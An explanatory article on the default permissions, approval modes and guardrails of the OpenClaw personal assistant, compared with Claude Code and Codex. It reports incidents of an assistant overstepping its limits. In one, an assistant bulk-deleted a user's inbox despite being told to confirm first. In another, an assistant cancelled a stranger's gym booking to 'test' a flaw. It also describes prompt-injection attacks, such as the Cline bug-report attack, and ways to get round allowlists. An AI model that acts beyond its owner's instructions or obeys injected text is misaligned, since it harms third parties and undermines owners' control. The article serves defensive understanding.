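# Default Permissions and Guardrails for Personal AI Assistants with Access to Their Host Computer

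## What a personal assistant with host access is, and whom it trusts

A personal AI assistant with host access is a program that lets a language model run commands and read or change files on its owner's computer, with the rights of the user account it runs under. It can delete a folder, install a program or send an email before anyone has read the model's output, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have similar abilities, mostly for work on software projects.

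OpenClaw is a widely used, open-source, general-purpose assistant. It appeared in November 2025 and was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life, including the inbox, calendar, browser and chat apps. Its developers publish its default permissions, and their reasons for them, in unusual detail. They also change the product quickly, so any statement about its defaults needs a date. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports 106 releases in the 230 days before work began on the large update of 30 August 2026.

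### From a chat message to a shell command

Suppose the owner is on a train and sends the assistant a Telegram message asking which folder on their home computer takes up the most space. The message goes first to the gateway, the always-running program that receives messages, runs the assistant and enforces its permissions. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per computer, which holds all the connections to messaging services. Control programs, such as the desktop app, also connect to it. On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens for these programs only on the machine itself, although OpenClaw's *Security* lists container images as a deliberate exception.

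The gateway checks that the sender may use the assistant and finds the session, the stored conversation the message belongs to. It then assembles the model's input. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the system prompt: a base prompt, any skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs), and background files from the assistant's workspace. The input also includes the chat history and a list of permitted tools. It all goes to the model, which often runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

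The model only produces text and cannot run anything itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is `exec`, which runs shell commands, and the argument might be `du -sh ~/*`, which lists the size of each folder. OpenClaw checks the arguments against the tool's schema before it acts. This check catches errors such as a missing field or a number where text belongs, but it doesn't assess whether the command is a good idea.

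The command can run on the gateway's own computer, on another device that the owner has paired with the gateway (a node), or in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs a command can reach. As of December 2026, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* lists sandboxing as off by default, so the command runs directly on the gateway's computer, which is called host exec. An operator can require an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses the particular action before it happens. The operator can also set an allowlist of what may run, and OpenClaw then refuses anything not on the list or refers it for approval. The default, full mode, uses neither.

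OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the host user, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), which examined the code as of February 2026. `du` can therefore measure any folder the owner can open, and `rm` could delete any file the owner can delete. The command's output goes back into the model's input, the model produces another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the job ends. The owner, on the train, reads that the videos folder is taking up the most space. A bigger request could have started hours of work in the same way, since the default time limit for a single model attempt is 48 hours.

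### Prompt injection

Much of the text in that cycle may come from people other than the owner. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction.

Suppose the owner asks for a summary of a pancake recipe on a website, and the cook has written at the foot of the page that any AI summarising the recipe should finish with the word "marmalade". The summary is accurate and ends with "marmalade". The model received the owner's request and the cook's sentence in the same stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which of the two has authority. OpenClaw puts markers around outside text to label it as untrusted, which helps, but the markers are also text, and the model may ignore them. The cook's instruction is harmless, but if the model has the `exec` tool, the cook could instead have written an instruction to run a shell command.

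Checking the sender would not have caught this, because the owner did send the request. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that the danger remains even when only the owner can message the assistant, since web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions. Eykholt and colleagues add photographs taken by a paired phone to this list. A sender check controls who may start a task, but it doesn't verify who wrote the material that the task brings in.

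Attackers have used the technique outside the laboratory. Krebs on Security, citing the security firm grith.ai, describes an attack on Cline, a coding assistant whose makers used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note on performance but contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker also exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, thousands of machines ran OpenClaw with full system access without their owners' consent.

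It is harder to say how often current models obey such text. OpenClaw's developers cite a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the model both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone may be higher. An assistant that read 200 hostile texts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, would obey at least one with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developers also cite published results in which human attackers who adapted to state-of-the-art defences succeeded more than 80% of the time.

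*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. If these had been independent and typical attacks, 6,000 failures would put the true success rate below roughly 0.05% with 95% confidence, but the emails were neither. One participant sent 20 variations in four minutes, and obvious attacks early in a batch made the model more suspicious of later ones until Irarrázaval changed the setup. The assistant also had written instructions never to reveal that file in response to an email, and after about 500 emails it recorded in its memory that a security exercise seemed to be under way. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to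 resist injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that a smaller model would have done worse. The trial is good evidence that a strong, forewarned model can guard one named secret, but an assistant that reads ordinary mail all day and may act on it has a harder job.

### Whom OpenClaw trusts

A threat model states what a system should protect, from whom, against which routes of attack, and what it leaves out. OpenClaw's threat model rests on a trust boundary, a line across which one party should not gain another's powers without permission. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* limits support to one such boundary per gateway. The operator, who is inside the boundary, is the person or mutually trusting team that runs the assistant and may change its settings. People who might attack one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

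Anyone who can message an assistant can in effect use its tools. If the assistant can read the accounts folder, anyone who can message it can ask for what the folder contains. Separate conversations do little to limit this. The session key looks like a credential, but it only routes a message to the right conversation. By default, an unsandboxed assistant with tools can also list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. OpenClaw has named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but its developers class them as aids to collaboration, not as a way to isolate tenants from each other.

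Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator, because the file `openclaw.json` holds the rules and a person who can rewrite it can switch them off. But the assistant itself runs under the account that owns the file, and Eykholt and colleagues point out that an injected instruction could in theory lead it to alter its own configuration or code and disable its protections one after another.

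The developers guard one part of that path, the built-in tool through which the model can change settings. An entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, describes how the guard failed. It relied on a manually maintained list of forbidden settings, which did not keep up as the product gained new settings. OpenClaw's later documentation instead describes a short list of the only settings the model may change. This protects only the settings tool, so a shell command run with the owner's rights could still change the same file.

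The developers derive an order of defence from these assumptions, and the first step is to decide who can talk to the assistant. On most chat services, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the assistant ignores the message until the operator approves the code. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* states that these codes expire after one hour and that each channel allows up to three pending requests. The operator can instead use a fixed allowlist of senders, accept direct messages from anyone, or accept none. The same page distinguishes who can trigger the assistant from what the model sees. By default, when an approved person replies to a message from someone who is not on the allowlist, the quoted message still reaches the model, so injected text can get past the identity check.

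Scope comes next, meaning which group chats, tools, files and devices the assistant can use. The model's own judgement comes last. The developers assume that someone will manage to manipulate the model, and they advise operators to limit the damage this can do. On their prompt injection page, they call the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer", but in the same passage they tell operators to keep enforced limits on anything that could do damage they would not accept.

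*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (March 2026), a study of 470 security advisories, concludes that OpenClaw's trust assumptions are defensible in closed systems but that its open-world deployment invalidates each of them. The study predates the August overhaul, so its count of flaws describes an older product. Its main objection is less dated, because a rule about who may send messages works well when messages are the only way to reach the assistant, and an assistant that browses the web and reads mail can be reached in many other ways.

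### Guardrails and trust boundaries

A guardrail is a check that reduces mistakes or abuse but, unlike a trust boundary, isn't guaranteed to stop a determined attacker. OpenClaw's developers class approvals and command allowlists as guardrails, although an approval prompt can look like a trust boundary. An approval covers the exact request and, where OpenClaw can identify one, the local script that the command will run, but not everything an interpreter might load afterwards. For example, the owner may read `report.py` and approve `python report.py`, only for a second file that the script imports to do the harm. The developers recommend sandboxes and separate machines for separation that has to hold against an adversary.

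Guardrails also differ in strength. The weakest is an instruction to the model. In February 2026, an OpenClaw assistant began bulk-deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and, as Krebs on Security recounts, had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved; her instruction was only text in the model's input, and no program enforced it. An approval prompt in the gateway is stronger because it holds back a shell command regardless of what text the model generates.

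Academic writers use the word "boundary" more loosely than OpenClaw's developers do. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) places one trust boundary between outside data and the model's reasoning, and another between that reasoning and the execution of commands. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) treats the gateway as a key boundary, which third-party skills extend. These are sensible places to look for attacks. OpenClaw's developers use the term only for lines they commit to defending, and they do not commit to keeping hostile text from influencing the model. Some of the disagreement about whether OpenClaw is secure comes from this difference in usage.

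### Three deployments

The same settings can be reasonable in one home or office and reckless in another, as three typical deployments show.

The dedicated machine has one owner, and the assistant has its own user account and logins. It might be an old desktop or a small rented server, both of which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests for an assistant that stays on all the time. The assistant works only on material the owner made, such as a folder of scanned receipts to sort, so there is almost no route for prompt injection. The remaining risks are the model's own mistakes and a bad skill or plugin. A machine with web search turned on no longer fits this description, because search brings in outside content.

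The everyday laptop also has one owner, but it holds personal mail, saved passwords and a browser in daily use. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that a lot of people are "just spinning this up on their laptop" without isolating it. The laptop has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick a system with all three into handing over the private data. The laptop still satisfies OpenClaw's rule of one trusted operator per gateway, because the rule applies only to people who give orders and not to strangers who send email.

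In the team channel, such as a Slack workspace, several people can message one assistant. OpenClaw's developers support this as long as the members trust each other. For a company team, OpenClaw's older guidance recommends a dedicated machine with its own accounts, and warns against signing it into anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. Any permitted member can make the assistant run commands within its limits, and a hostile document that one member shares can affect the team's shared files and credentials. Membership also changes over time, so if every channel member can message the assistant, a contractor who joins for a week can direct its tools as freely as the colleague who installed it.

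## How a command is allowed or refused

The contractor in the team channel can ask for any command, but OpenClaw decides whether each one runs. A gateway can host several agents, each a configured assistant with its own workspace and rules. OpenClaw checks whether the agent has the `exec` tool and works out where the command would run. It then compares the permissions requested in the gateway's configuration with those allowed by that machine's own policy. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* notes that Claude Code and Codex, like OpenClaw, enforce approvals in program code. The details below describe OpenClaw as of early December 2026.

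### Whether the agent has the command tool

Tool policy consists of lists of tool names to allow or deny. The operator can write these lists for the whole gateway, for one agent or for one model provider, and sandboxed sessions have an additional list. A denial always overrides an allowance. If an allow list has any entries, OpenClaw blocks every tool that isn't on it. The operator can also start from a ready-made profile, and the messaging profile can leave out `exec`.

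OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* calls tool policy "the hard stop". If tool policy denies the `exec` tool, neither the chat command `/exec`, which adjusts how commands run, nor elevated mode, which moves commands out of an ordinary sandbox, can restore it.

Tool policy filters tools by name, not by what they do. Suppose an operator wants an assistant that can read a project but not change it, and therefore denies the file-writing tool, `write`. If `exec` is still available, the assistant can delete a file by running `rm notes.txt`, because the command has the owner's rights regardless of the tool list. Similarly, denying the `read` tool doesn't keep files private, because a shell command can print them.

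Even the file tools' names can mislead. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* explains that allowing `write` also allows `apply_patch`, a tool for editing several files at once, but that denying `write` does not deny `apply_patch`. For a read-only agent, the developers advise denying the tools that run code as well as those that change files, unless a sandbox or a separate machine enforces the restriction. An operator can also put a single session in read-only mode, in which OpenClaw removes its own file-changing tools and refuses `exec`.

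### Where the command would run

The setting `tools.exec.host` defaults to `auto`, which sends a command to the session's sandbox if one is active and to the gateway's own computer otherwise. Sandboxing is off by default, so commands usually go to the gateway's computer.

If the model's request specifies a sandbox and none exists, the request fails, and OpenClaw does not run the command on the host. While a sandbox is active, `auto` also rejects requests to run a command on the gateway's computer or on a paired device.

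Where a command runs determines which machine's policy applies. A paired Mac has its own approvals policy, and the gateway's configuration also applies to it. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes the ability to run commands on a paired Mac as remote code execution, and notes that pairing establishes the device's identity but does not approve individual commands. An operator could therefore let the assistant work freely on a rented server but require approval for every unfamiliar command on the laptop paired with it.

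### What the configuration requests and the host permits

The gateway's configuration holds the requested policy, mainly in `tools.exec.mode`, which the operator can set globally or per agent. The machine that would run the command holds the host policy in its approvals document, a database record that contains default values, settings for each agent and the allowlists.

Both layers come down to two values. `security` determines which commands may run: none (`deny`), only those on the allowlist (`allowlist`), or any (`full`). `ask` determines when OpenClaw prompts a person: never (`off`), when a command isn't on the allowlist (`on-miss`), or every time (`always`). A mode is a name for one pair of values. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five:

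| Mode | `security` | `ask` | What OpenClaw does with a host command |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | `deny` | `off` | Refuses it |
| `allowlist` | `allowlist` | `off` | Runs it if it is on the allowlist; otherwise refuses it without asking |
| `ask` | `allowlist` | `on-miss` | Runs it if it is on the allowlist; otherwise asks a person |
| `auto` | `allowlist` | `on-miss` | Runs it if it is on the allowlist; otherwise sends it, if eligible, to a reviewing model, which can allow it once, deny it or refer it to a person |
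| `full` | `full` | `off` | Runs it without an ordinary prompt |

The `ask` and `auto` modes have the same `security` and `ask` values, and only the reviewing model distinguishes them. The effect of `ask: off` depends on `security`. An unlisted command fails without a prompt in `allowlist` mode but runs without one in `full` mode. No mode corresponds to `ask: always`, so an operator who wants a prompt for every command has to keep the two older settings, `security` and `ask`, instead of using a mode.

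When the two layers differ, the stricter one normally applies. If the configuration requests `full` but the host policy is `deny`, OpenClaw refuses the command. If the host policy is `security: full` with `ask: always`, it prompts. If the configuration requests `deny`, OpenClaw blocks commands even on a host that would permit everything.

Commands therefore run without prompts only when both layers are open. Both are open on a new installation, and the next section examines the developers' stated reasons for this. Tightening either layer is enough to restrict commands, but an operator who tightened both and then loosens only the configuration will still get prompts. The command `openclaw approvals get` prints the requested policy, the host policy and the combined result, so it is the quickest way to find out why a command was blocked.

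A person can also change the policy for a single message. Adding `/exec ask=always` to a task makes OpenClaw ask a person about each command in that run, and the usual policy applies again from the next message. The model can request stricter prompting for one command, but not looser. OpenClaw ignores that request if the task came from a chat channel and the host's `ask` value is `off`.

### Exceptions

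An administrator can exempt a session on the gateway's computer from the host policy. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes a Full Access setting for individual sessions, which requires the `operator.admin` permission. In a session with this setting, commands run without approval even if the gateway's approvals document is stricter. A session that only inherits `full` from the configuration is not exempt.

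When the host policy is `allowlist` and an administrator opens a Full Access session, the session suspends both the prompts and the host's own limits. Adding `ask=always` to a message restores the prompts for that message but not the host's limits. Tightening `security` for the message restores those limits. Tool policy and required sandboxes apply throughout.

Elevated mode is a weaker override. `/elevated full` runs commands outside an ordinary sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Elevated mode*, this command skips approvals only if the resolved policy is already `security: full` and `ask: off`, so a host that requires prompts will still show them.

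Another exception applies when an operator turns on `strictInlineEval`, which is off by default. OpenClaw then requires approval, even in ordinary `full` mode, when it recognises a command that contains program code, such as `python -c` followed by a line of Python. Full Access sessions on the gateway skip this check, as do elevated commands when both layers already permit everything.

Scheduled jobs can bypass the agent's command policy. An administrator can give a job a fixed shell command, which the gateway runs on schedule without calling a model. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* states that `tools.exec.mode`, approval prompts and the agent's tool lists do not govern these commands. The safeguard is the restriction on creating or editing the job, which again requires `operator.admin`.

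A Full Access session can also indirectly weaken a ban on `exec`. The assistant has a separate tool for asking OpenClaw to make lasting changes, such as installing a plugin or configuring a service. If someone has explicitly selected Full Access for the session, OpenClaw can make permitted changes without approval, even if they enable code to run on the host and the assistant's own `exec` tool is denied. Setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to `false` sends these changes to a person for approval instead.

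The modes also work differently when OpenClaw hands a session to another company's coding agent. With Claude Code, OpenClaw still enforces its command policy, using Claude Code's permission requests and hooks (points where outside code can intervene). With Codex, both `deny` and `allowlist` block all local commands, including those on the allowlist.

### When nobody can answer a prompt

An approval prompt may go unanswered because the owner is asleep or no connected app can display it. OpenClaw then uses a host setting called `askFallback`, which has three possible values.

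OpenClaw's `askFallback` setting determines what happens when an approval prompt cannot reach anyone. With `deny`, the default, OpenClaw refuses the command. With `allowlist`, it runs only commands that match the allowlist. With `full`, the fallback adds no restriction of its own, but any allowlist requirement in the main policy still applies. Setting `askFallback: full` therefore lets a command run on a host with `security: full` and `ask: always`, but it does not let an unlisted command through in `ask` mode.

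Some commands, including program code that `strictInlineEval` catches, need explicit approval. If no answer arrives, no value of `askFallback` can approve them.

A prompt that does reach someone expires after 30 minutes by default. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the fallback as applying to expired prompts too, whereas the advanced guide of the same name describes expiry as a refusal. The default fallback is to refuse, so the result is the same either way. An operator who chooses a looser fallback should test what happens when a prompt expires.

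OpenClaw's presets set these values together. The `cautious` preset uses an allowlist, prompts for unlisted commands and sets the fallback to `deny`. The `yolo` preset opens both layers and sets the fallback to `full`.

### One command in three configurations

Suppose the assistant proposes this command from the owner's home folder:

`rsync -a --delete Photos/ /mnt/backup/Photos/`

A command might copy a photo folder to a backup drive and delete anything from the backup that is no longer in the original. This is an ordinary way to keep two folders identical, but if someone had emptied the photo folder by mistake, the command would empty the backup too.

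When both layers are set to `full`, as on a new installation, neither requires an allowlist or a prompt. The agent has `exec` and no sandbox is active, so the command runs immediately, at any hour. The owner learns about it from the assistant's reply, after any deletions have happened.

When the configuration is set to `full` but the owner has set the host to `security: allowlist`, `ask: on-miss` and `askFallback: deny`, the stricter host policy applies. `rsync` isn't on the allowlist, so OpenClaw holds the command and sends a prompt. On a Mac, the prompt shows the full command and the folder it would run in. The owner can refuse, allow it once or, where the request qualifies, always allow it in that folder. Permanent approval covers only the same command with the same arguments, so if the assistant later tries to run it from another folder or without `--delete`, OpenClaw prompts the owner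 again.

**The same cautious host, unattended.** The owner schedules a nightly job that tells the assistant to back up the photos. At three in the morning, the model proposes the same `rsync` command, and OpenClaw again requires approval. OpenClaw doesn't send approval prompts from scheduled jobs to chat channels such as Telegram, because the owner would get a new one each time the job ran. It sends them only to connected apps that can handle approvals, such as its web interface or its desktop and phone apps. If one is connected, the job waits for an answer. Otherwise, OpenClaw refuses the command immediately, the photos aren't backed up that night, and the job's error message explains how to change the policy.

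The owner can prepare for this by running the job during the day and choosing "Always allow" when the prompt appears. This creates a standing grant for that job, covering the exact command text, folder and requested environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts). OpenClaw prompts again if any of these differs by even one byte. A substantive edit to the job also ends the grant, even if the owner later reverses the edit. Pausing and resuming the job does not. By default a grant lasts until someone revokes it, so an operator who wants periodic review has to set an expiry.

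Such a precise grant works poorly with a model, because the model writes the command again every night. If it writes `-av` instead of `-a` one night, the grant no longer matches and the backup fails, even though the added `v` only makes `rsync` list the files it copies. For a command that never needs to change, a scheduled job with a fixed shell command is more dependable. The job skips the nightly approval check, but the model no longer writes the command.

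### How an allowlist matches a command

The `allowlist`, `ask` and `auto` modes depend on matching commands against an allowlist. Each agent has its own allowlist, but the command `openclaw approvals allowlist add` adds an entry to every agent's list unless the operator names an agent.

An entry can be a bare program name or a path. The entry `rg`, the name of a text-search program, matches when the assistant runs `rg` and the computer finds the program in its usual search folders. It doesn't match `./rg` or `/tmp/rg`, which could be different programs with the same name. A path such as `/opt/homebrew/bin/rg` matches only the program at that location. Paths can contain wildcards, so `~/.local/bin/*` matches every program in that folder, including any added later.

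An entry written by hand normally allows a program to run with any arguments. Adding `git` to let the assistant check a project's status also lets it push changes to a server. The operator can narrow an entry with `argPattern`, a regular expression (a text pattern) that the arguments must match. An entry for `python3` with the pattern `^safe\.py$` allows `python3 safe.py` but not `python3 other.py`. The symbols `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end of the arguments. Without them, the pattern could also match longer arguments that contain `safe.py`. A second `python3` entry without a pattern would undo the restriction, because OpenClaw uses that entry when the arguments don't match the first one's pattern.

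Shell users often join commands, as in `git status && rg TODO`, where the shell runs the second command if the first succeeds. OpenClaw allows the whole line only if every part satisfies the allowlist, so an unlisted command can't run just because it is joined to a listed one. Allowlist mode doesn't support redirections, the symbols that send a command's output to a file, because they could let a program that only prints text overwrite files.

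A few text filters, called "safe bins", run without an entry. By default these are `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`, which can shorten or count text that another command passes to them. OpenClaw rejects file names as arguments to these filters, so `head` can trim another command's output but cannot open a file. It also requires the programs to come from trusted system folders. The operator can add other filters, but OpenClaw always refuses `awk`, `sed` and `jq` as safe bins because it cannot verify that they will only process the text they receive.

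If the operator turns on `autoAllowSkills`, programs referenced by known skills also count as allowlisted on paired devices. Installing a skill then changes which commands can run without a prompt, so an operator who wants to approve every entry should leave the setting off.

### Why allowing Python allows nearly anything

An allowlist is most useful when each program does a limited job. `wc` counts words and lines, whatever its arguments. An interpreter such as Python runs any code the assistant gives it, and that code can delete files, read passwords, contact a server or start other programs. An entry for `python3`, `node`, `ruby` or `bash` with no argument pattern therefore gives the assistant almost everything that `full` mode would, even though the mode is still set to `allowlist`.

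`strictInlineEval` closes part of this gap by requiring approval for code written directly into the command, but it doesn't cover code in a file. If the assistant can write a file and run Python on it, the command checked against the allowlist contains only an approved program and a file name. An argument pattern such as `^safe\.py$` is better, but it still checks the script's name, not its contents. It protects the computer only if the assistant cannot edit `safe.py` or anything the script loads.

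Less obvious programs such as `make`, `find`, `xargs` and `sed` raise the same problem because they can also carry instructions or start other commands, and `strictInlineEval` recognises some of these uses. An operator who builds an allowlist from a log of harmless past commands could easily include several of these programs. The developers recommend keeping interpreters out of the safe bins and, where an allowlist must include one, turning on `strictInlineEval` and leaving approval prompts enabled.

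### When OpenClaw and the shell read a command differently

OpenClaw has to determine what a command will do before the shell runs it. It splits the text into programs and arguments and compares them with the allowlist. The shell then parses the same text by its own rules, which are complicated and vary between shells. If OpenClaw parses the command differently from the shell, it can approve one action while the computer performs another, even if every entry in the allowlist is sensible.

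In a post about its security plans, OpenClaw acknowledges that matching text is not enough, because a check of the outer command would miss any command nested inside it. The gateway now examines the inner commands in common cases. It refuses several kinds of shell syntax that it cannot evaluate reliably, as well as forms of PowerShell, the Windows command language, that it cannot interpret. For safe bins, it makes the shell treat the arguments as literal text, so the program receives the same arguments that OpenClaw checked.

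Refusing unclear commands means refusing many harmless ones. The macOS app is the strictest, treating any command that contains a pipe, a chain or similar shell syntax as unlisted, so a command that is allowed on a Linux gateway can trigger a prompt on a paired Mac. But refusals offer no protection when OpenClaw incorrectly parses a command that looks simple, because they depend on OpenClaw detecting that a command is unclear. The macOS rule also doesn't apply if the shell program itself is on the allowlist, so an operator who adds the shell to stop the prompts also removes the check.

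## Whether full access without prompts is a sound default

A new OpenClaw installation starts in full mode with no sandbox, so it does none of the matching described above. OpenClaw's developers chose this default deliberately, after using stricter ones earlier in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI ship stricter defaults for their coding agents.

### How the default changed during 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenClaw's default policy made a paired Mac refuse every host command until its owner loosened the policy. GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), a security advisory of 3 March, reports that default installations used `security=deny`, which protected them from a flaw in allowlist matching. The flaw let an entry for `echo` also match a different program called `echo` in the current folder. The advisory covers only paired Macs, so the gateway's own computer may have followed a different rule.

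In early March the developers also restricted the tools that a new agent has by default. The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.3.2 list a new default tool profile, `messaging`, as a breaking change, meaning one that may require users to adapt. The profile left out the tools for running commands and for reading and writing files, so a new assistant could converse and send messages but do little else on the computer.

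Users noticed the change within days. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), a 6 March article on a community site, collects complaints from Reddit, help forums and GitHub. One person reported on GitHub that their agent had lost `exec`, `read` and `write` and had become a chat-only assistant. Another asked OpenClaw to read a file in its workspace and found that the `read` tool was unavailable. Users could restore the tools by changing one setting from `messaging` to `coding`, but they had to find the setting first. CoClaw sampled public threads over four days and did not count satisfied users. The article also discusses how much search traffic the controversy could bring, which is a reason to discount its dramatic tone somewhat. The GitHub reports are stronger evidence because the symptoms they describe match the release notes.

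OpenClaw's developers reversed the change the same month, in release 2026.3.7. The fix made `coding` the default profile for new local installations, which restored the file and command tools, but did not change any profile an operator had chosen. They also rewrote a line in the setup guide that had called these tools opt-in.

OpenClaw changed its default command policy in early April. According to the notes for release 2026.4.2, commands on the gateway's computer and on paired devices now default to full mode, which the developers nickname YOLO mode. An assistant with no policy of its own can therefore run commands without asking. The notes list this among ordinary changes, and the only breaking changes they list are two relocated plugin settings, for searching X and fetching web pages. An operator who read only the breaking changes would have missed the new default.

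The release notes give no reason for the new default. They also list several repairs to the approval system, including fixes for allowlist enforcement on Windows and approval buttons in Telegram. Approvals were evidently causing trouble at the time, which may have influenced the decision. In later documentation, the developers explain the default by saying that OpenClaw has one trusted operator.

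By the end of May, OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* had introduced an alternative, `auto` mode, which uses a reviewing model. In the post, the developers describe full mode as "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". They still left full mode as the default and made `auto` opt-in, but said they would consider making `auto` the default for more users if it proved useful.

Since then the developers' advice and their default have differed. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended `auto` for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default", although the program shipped with `full`. By late November the developers had removed the heading but kept the recommendation. As of 25 November, *Exec approvals* still listed `full` with prompts off as the default for the gateway's computer and paired devices. The newest stable release in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes*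 (2026), version 2026.11.3 of 10 November, added no configuration options. Users who want to follow the recommendation for coding agents therefore have to change the default setting.

### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

Anthropic has also reduced the number of prompts, but it uses a second model to review actions instead. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode, which asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's documentation as of 24 November 2026, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onwards. In auto mode, a separate model reviews most shell commands before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request or appear to follow hostile text. Claude Code can mostly read files and edit them in the project folder without review. Anthropic warns that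 the mode "does not guarantee safety", and Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in it by default.

Claude Code is stricter when it runs from a script. From version 2.1.302, scripted runs start in Manual mode, and Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance, for example with a rule that allows a particular command.

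Claude Code also has an equivalent of full mode, but users have to select it. A project's own settings files cannot turn it on, so opening a downloaded project does not enable it. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks launching any autonomous agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox, including agents from other developers. As worded, this rule would cover starting OpenClaw with its default settings.

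Codex relies first on a sandbox enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026, the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project folder, with network access off. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. As of May 2026, the user answered these requests by default but could choose to have a reviewing agent do so. To remove both protections, a user has to choose the approval policy `never` and the sandbox mode `danger-full-access`.

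The products differ most clearly when an agent wants to run a command that changes files outside its project:

| Product | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, November 2026 | The command runs |
| Claude Code with a user present, November 2026 | A second model allows or blocks it |
| Claude Code run from a script, November 2026 | Claude Code refuses it, unless someone approved it in advance |
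| Codex with the `on-request` policy, mid-2026 | The sandbox prevents it, and Codex asks the user |

This comparison is a little unfair to OpenClaw. Nearly everything a coding agent needs to change is in one project folder, so its makers can restrict it to that folder without blocking much useful work. A personal assistant may have to tidy the downloads folder, back up photos to another drive and install a printer driver. A sandbox limited to one folder would block all three jobs.

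Anthropic also supplies a default reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 5, although users can choose another. OpenClaw's operators bring their own models. Unless they choose a separate reviewer, `auto` uses the same model that runs the agent, so a small local model would judge its own commands. This is an obstacle to making `auto` the default for everyone. Anthropic has a smaller version of this problem and starts the session in Manual mode when the user's model doesn't support auto mode. OpenClaw could similarly send commands to a person when no suitable reviewer is available.

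### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls command execution without prompts a "trusted single-operator default" and "intentional UX" (user experience). The reasoning is that the owner could type any command into a terminal without asking anyone, and only the owner can give the assistant orders. A prompt would therefore only ask the owner to authorise their own request.

The case for full access without prompts is convincing when the command follows directly from the request. If the owner asks which folder is largest and the assistant runs `du`, a prompt adds nothing. But owners often specify a goal and leave the method to the assistant. Someone who asks it to free up disk space has approved the goal, but may have strong views about which files to delete.

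*11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) quotes a message from an OpenClaw assistant about a case from August 2026. While using an Australian gym's booking website, the assistant found that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It "tested" this on the person at the top of a waiting list, and the cancellation went through, moving its owner from fourth place to third. No attacker was involved, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, and the assistant was pursuing its owner's interests. The person who lost their place was not part of OpenClaw's trust model. An approval prompt would have given the owner a chance to refuse, but it might not have prevented the cancellation, since the owner would have had to recognise it in a technical web request.

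The developers distinguish the model from the operator elsewhere. OSV's entry on the settings tool describes a "model-to-operator trust boundary", which was supposed to stop a manipulated model from making dangerous configuration changes. Under the default, the same model can run shell commands with the operator's full rights. If the model can't be trusted to use the settings tool without a guard, it is hard to see why it should have unrestricted use of the shell, which is more powerful.

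Outside text also weakens the premise, because a gateway with one trusted operator can still receive text from thousands of strangers. When introducing the August update, Hannes Rudolph, community manager of the OpenClaw Foundation, suggested a simple first task in which the assistant watches the owner's inbox for emails from their children's school and sends a Telegram message when something important arrives. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can send text to this assistant. The task requires reading mail and sending messages, but no shell commands. The default `coding` profile still gives the assistant the `exec` tool, and under full mode a hostile email that succeeds in steering the model can make it use that tool.

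The defaults also follow OpenClaw's own order of defence unevenly. The identity settings are strict, but scope is mostly open because the agent has the command tool and no sandbox, so little limits the damage a manipulated model can do.

Approval prompts can catch accidents and crude attacks, although the developers fairly point out that they are only guardrails and not a strong defence. An operator who keeps the defaults has neither prompts nor a sandbox.

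### Co-users and exposed gateways

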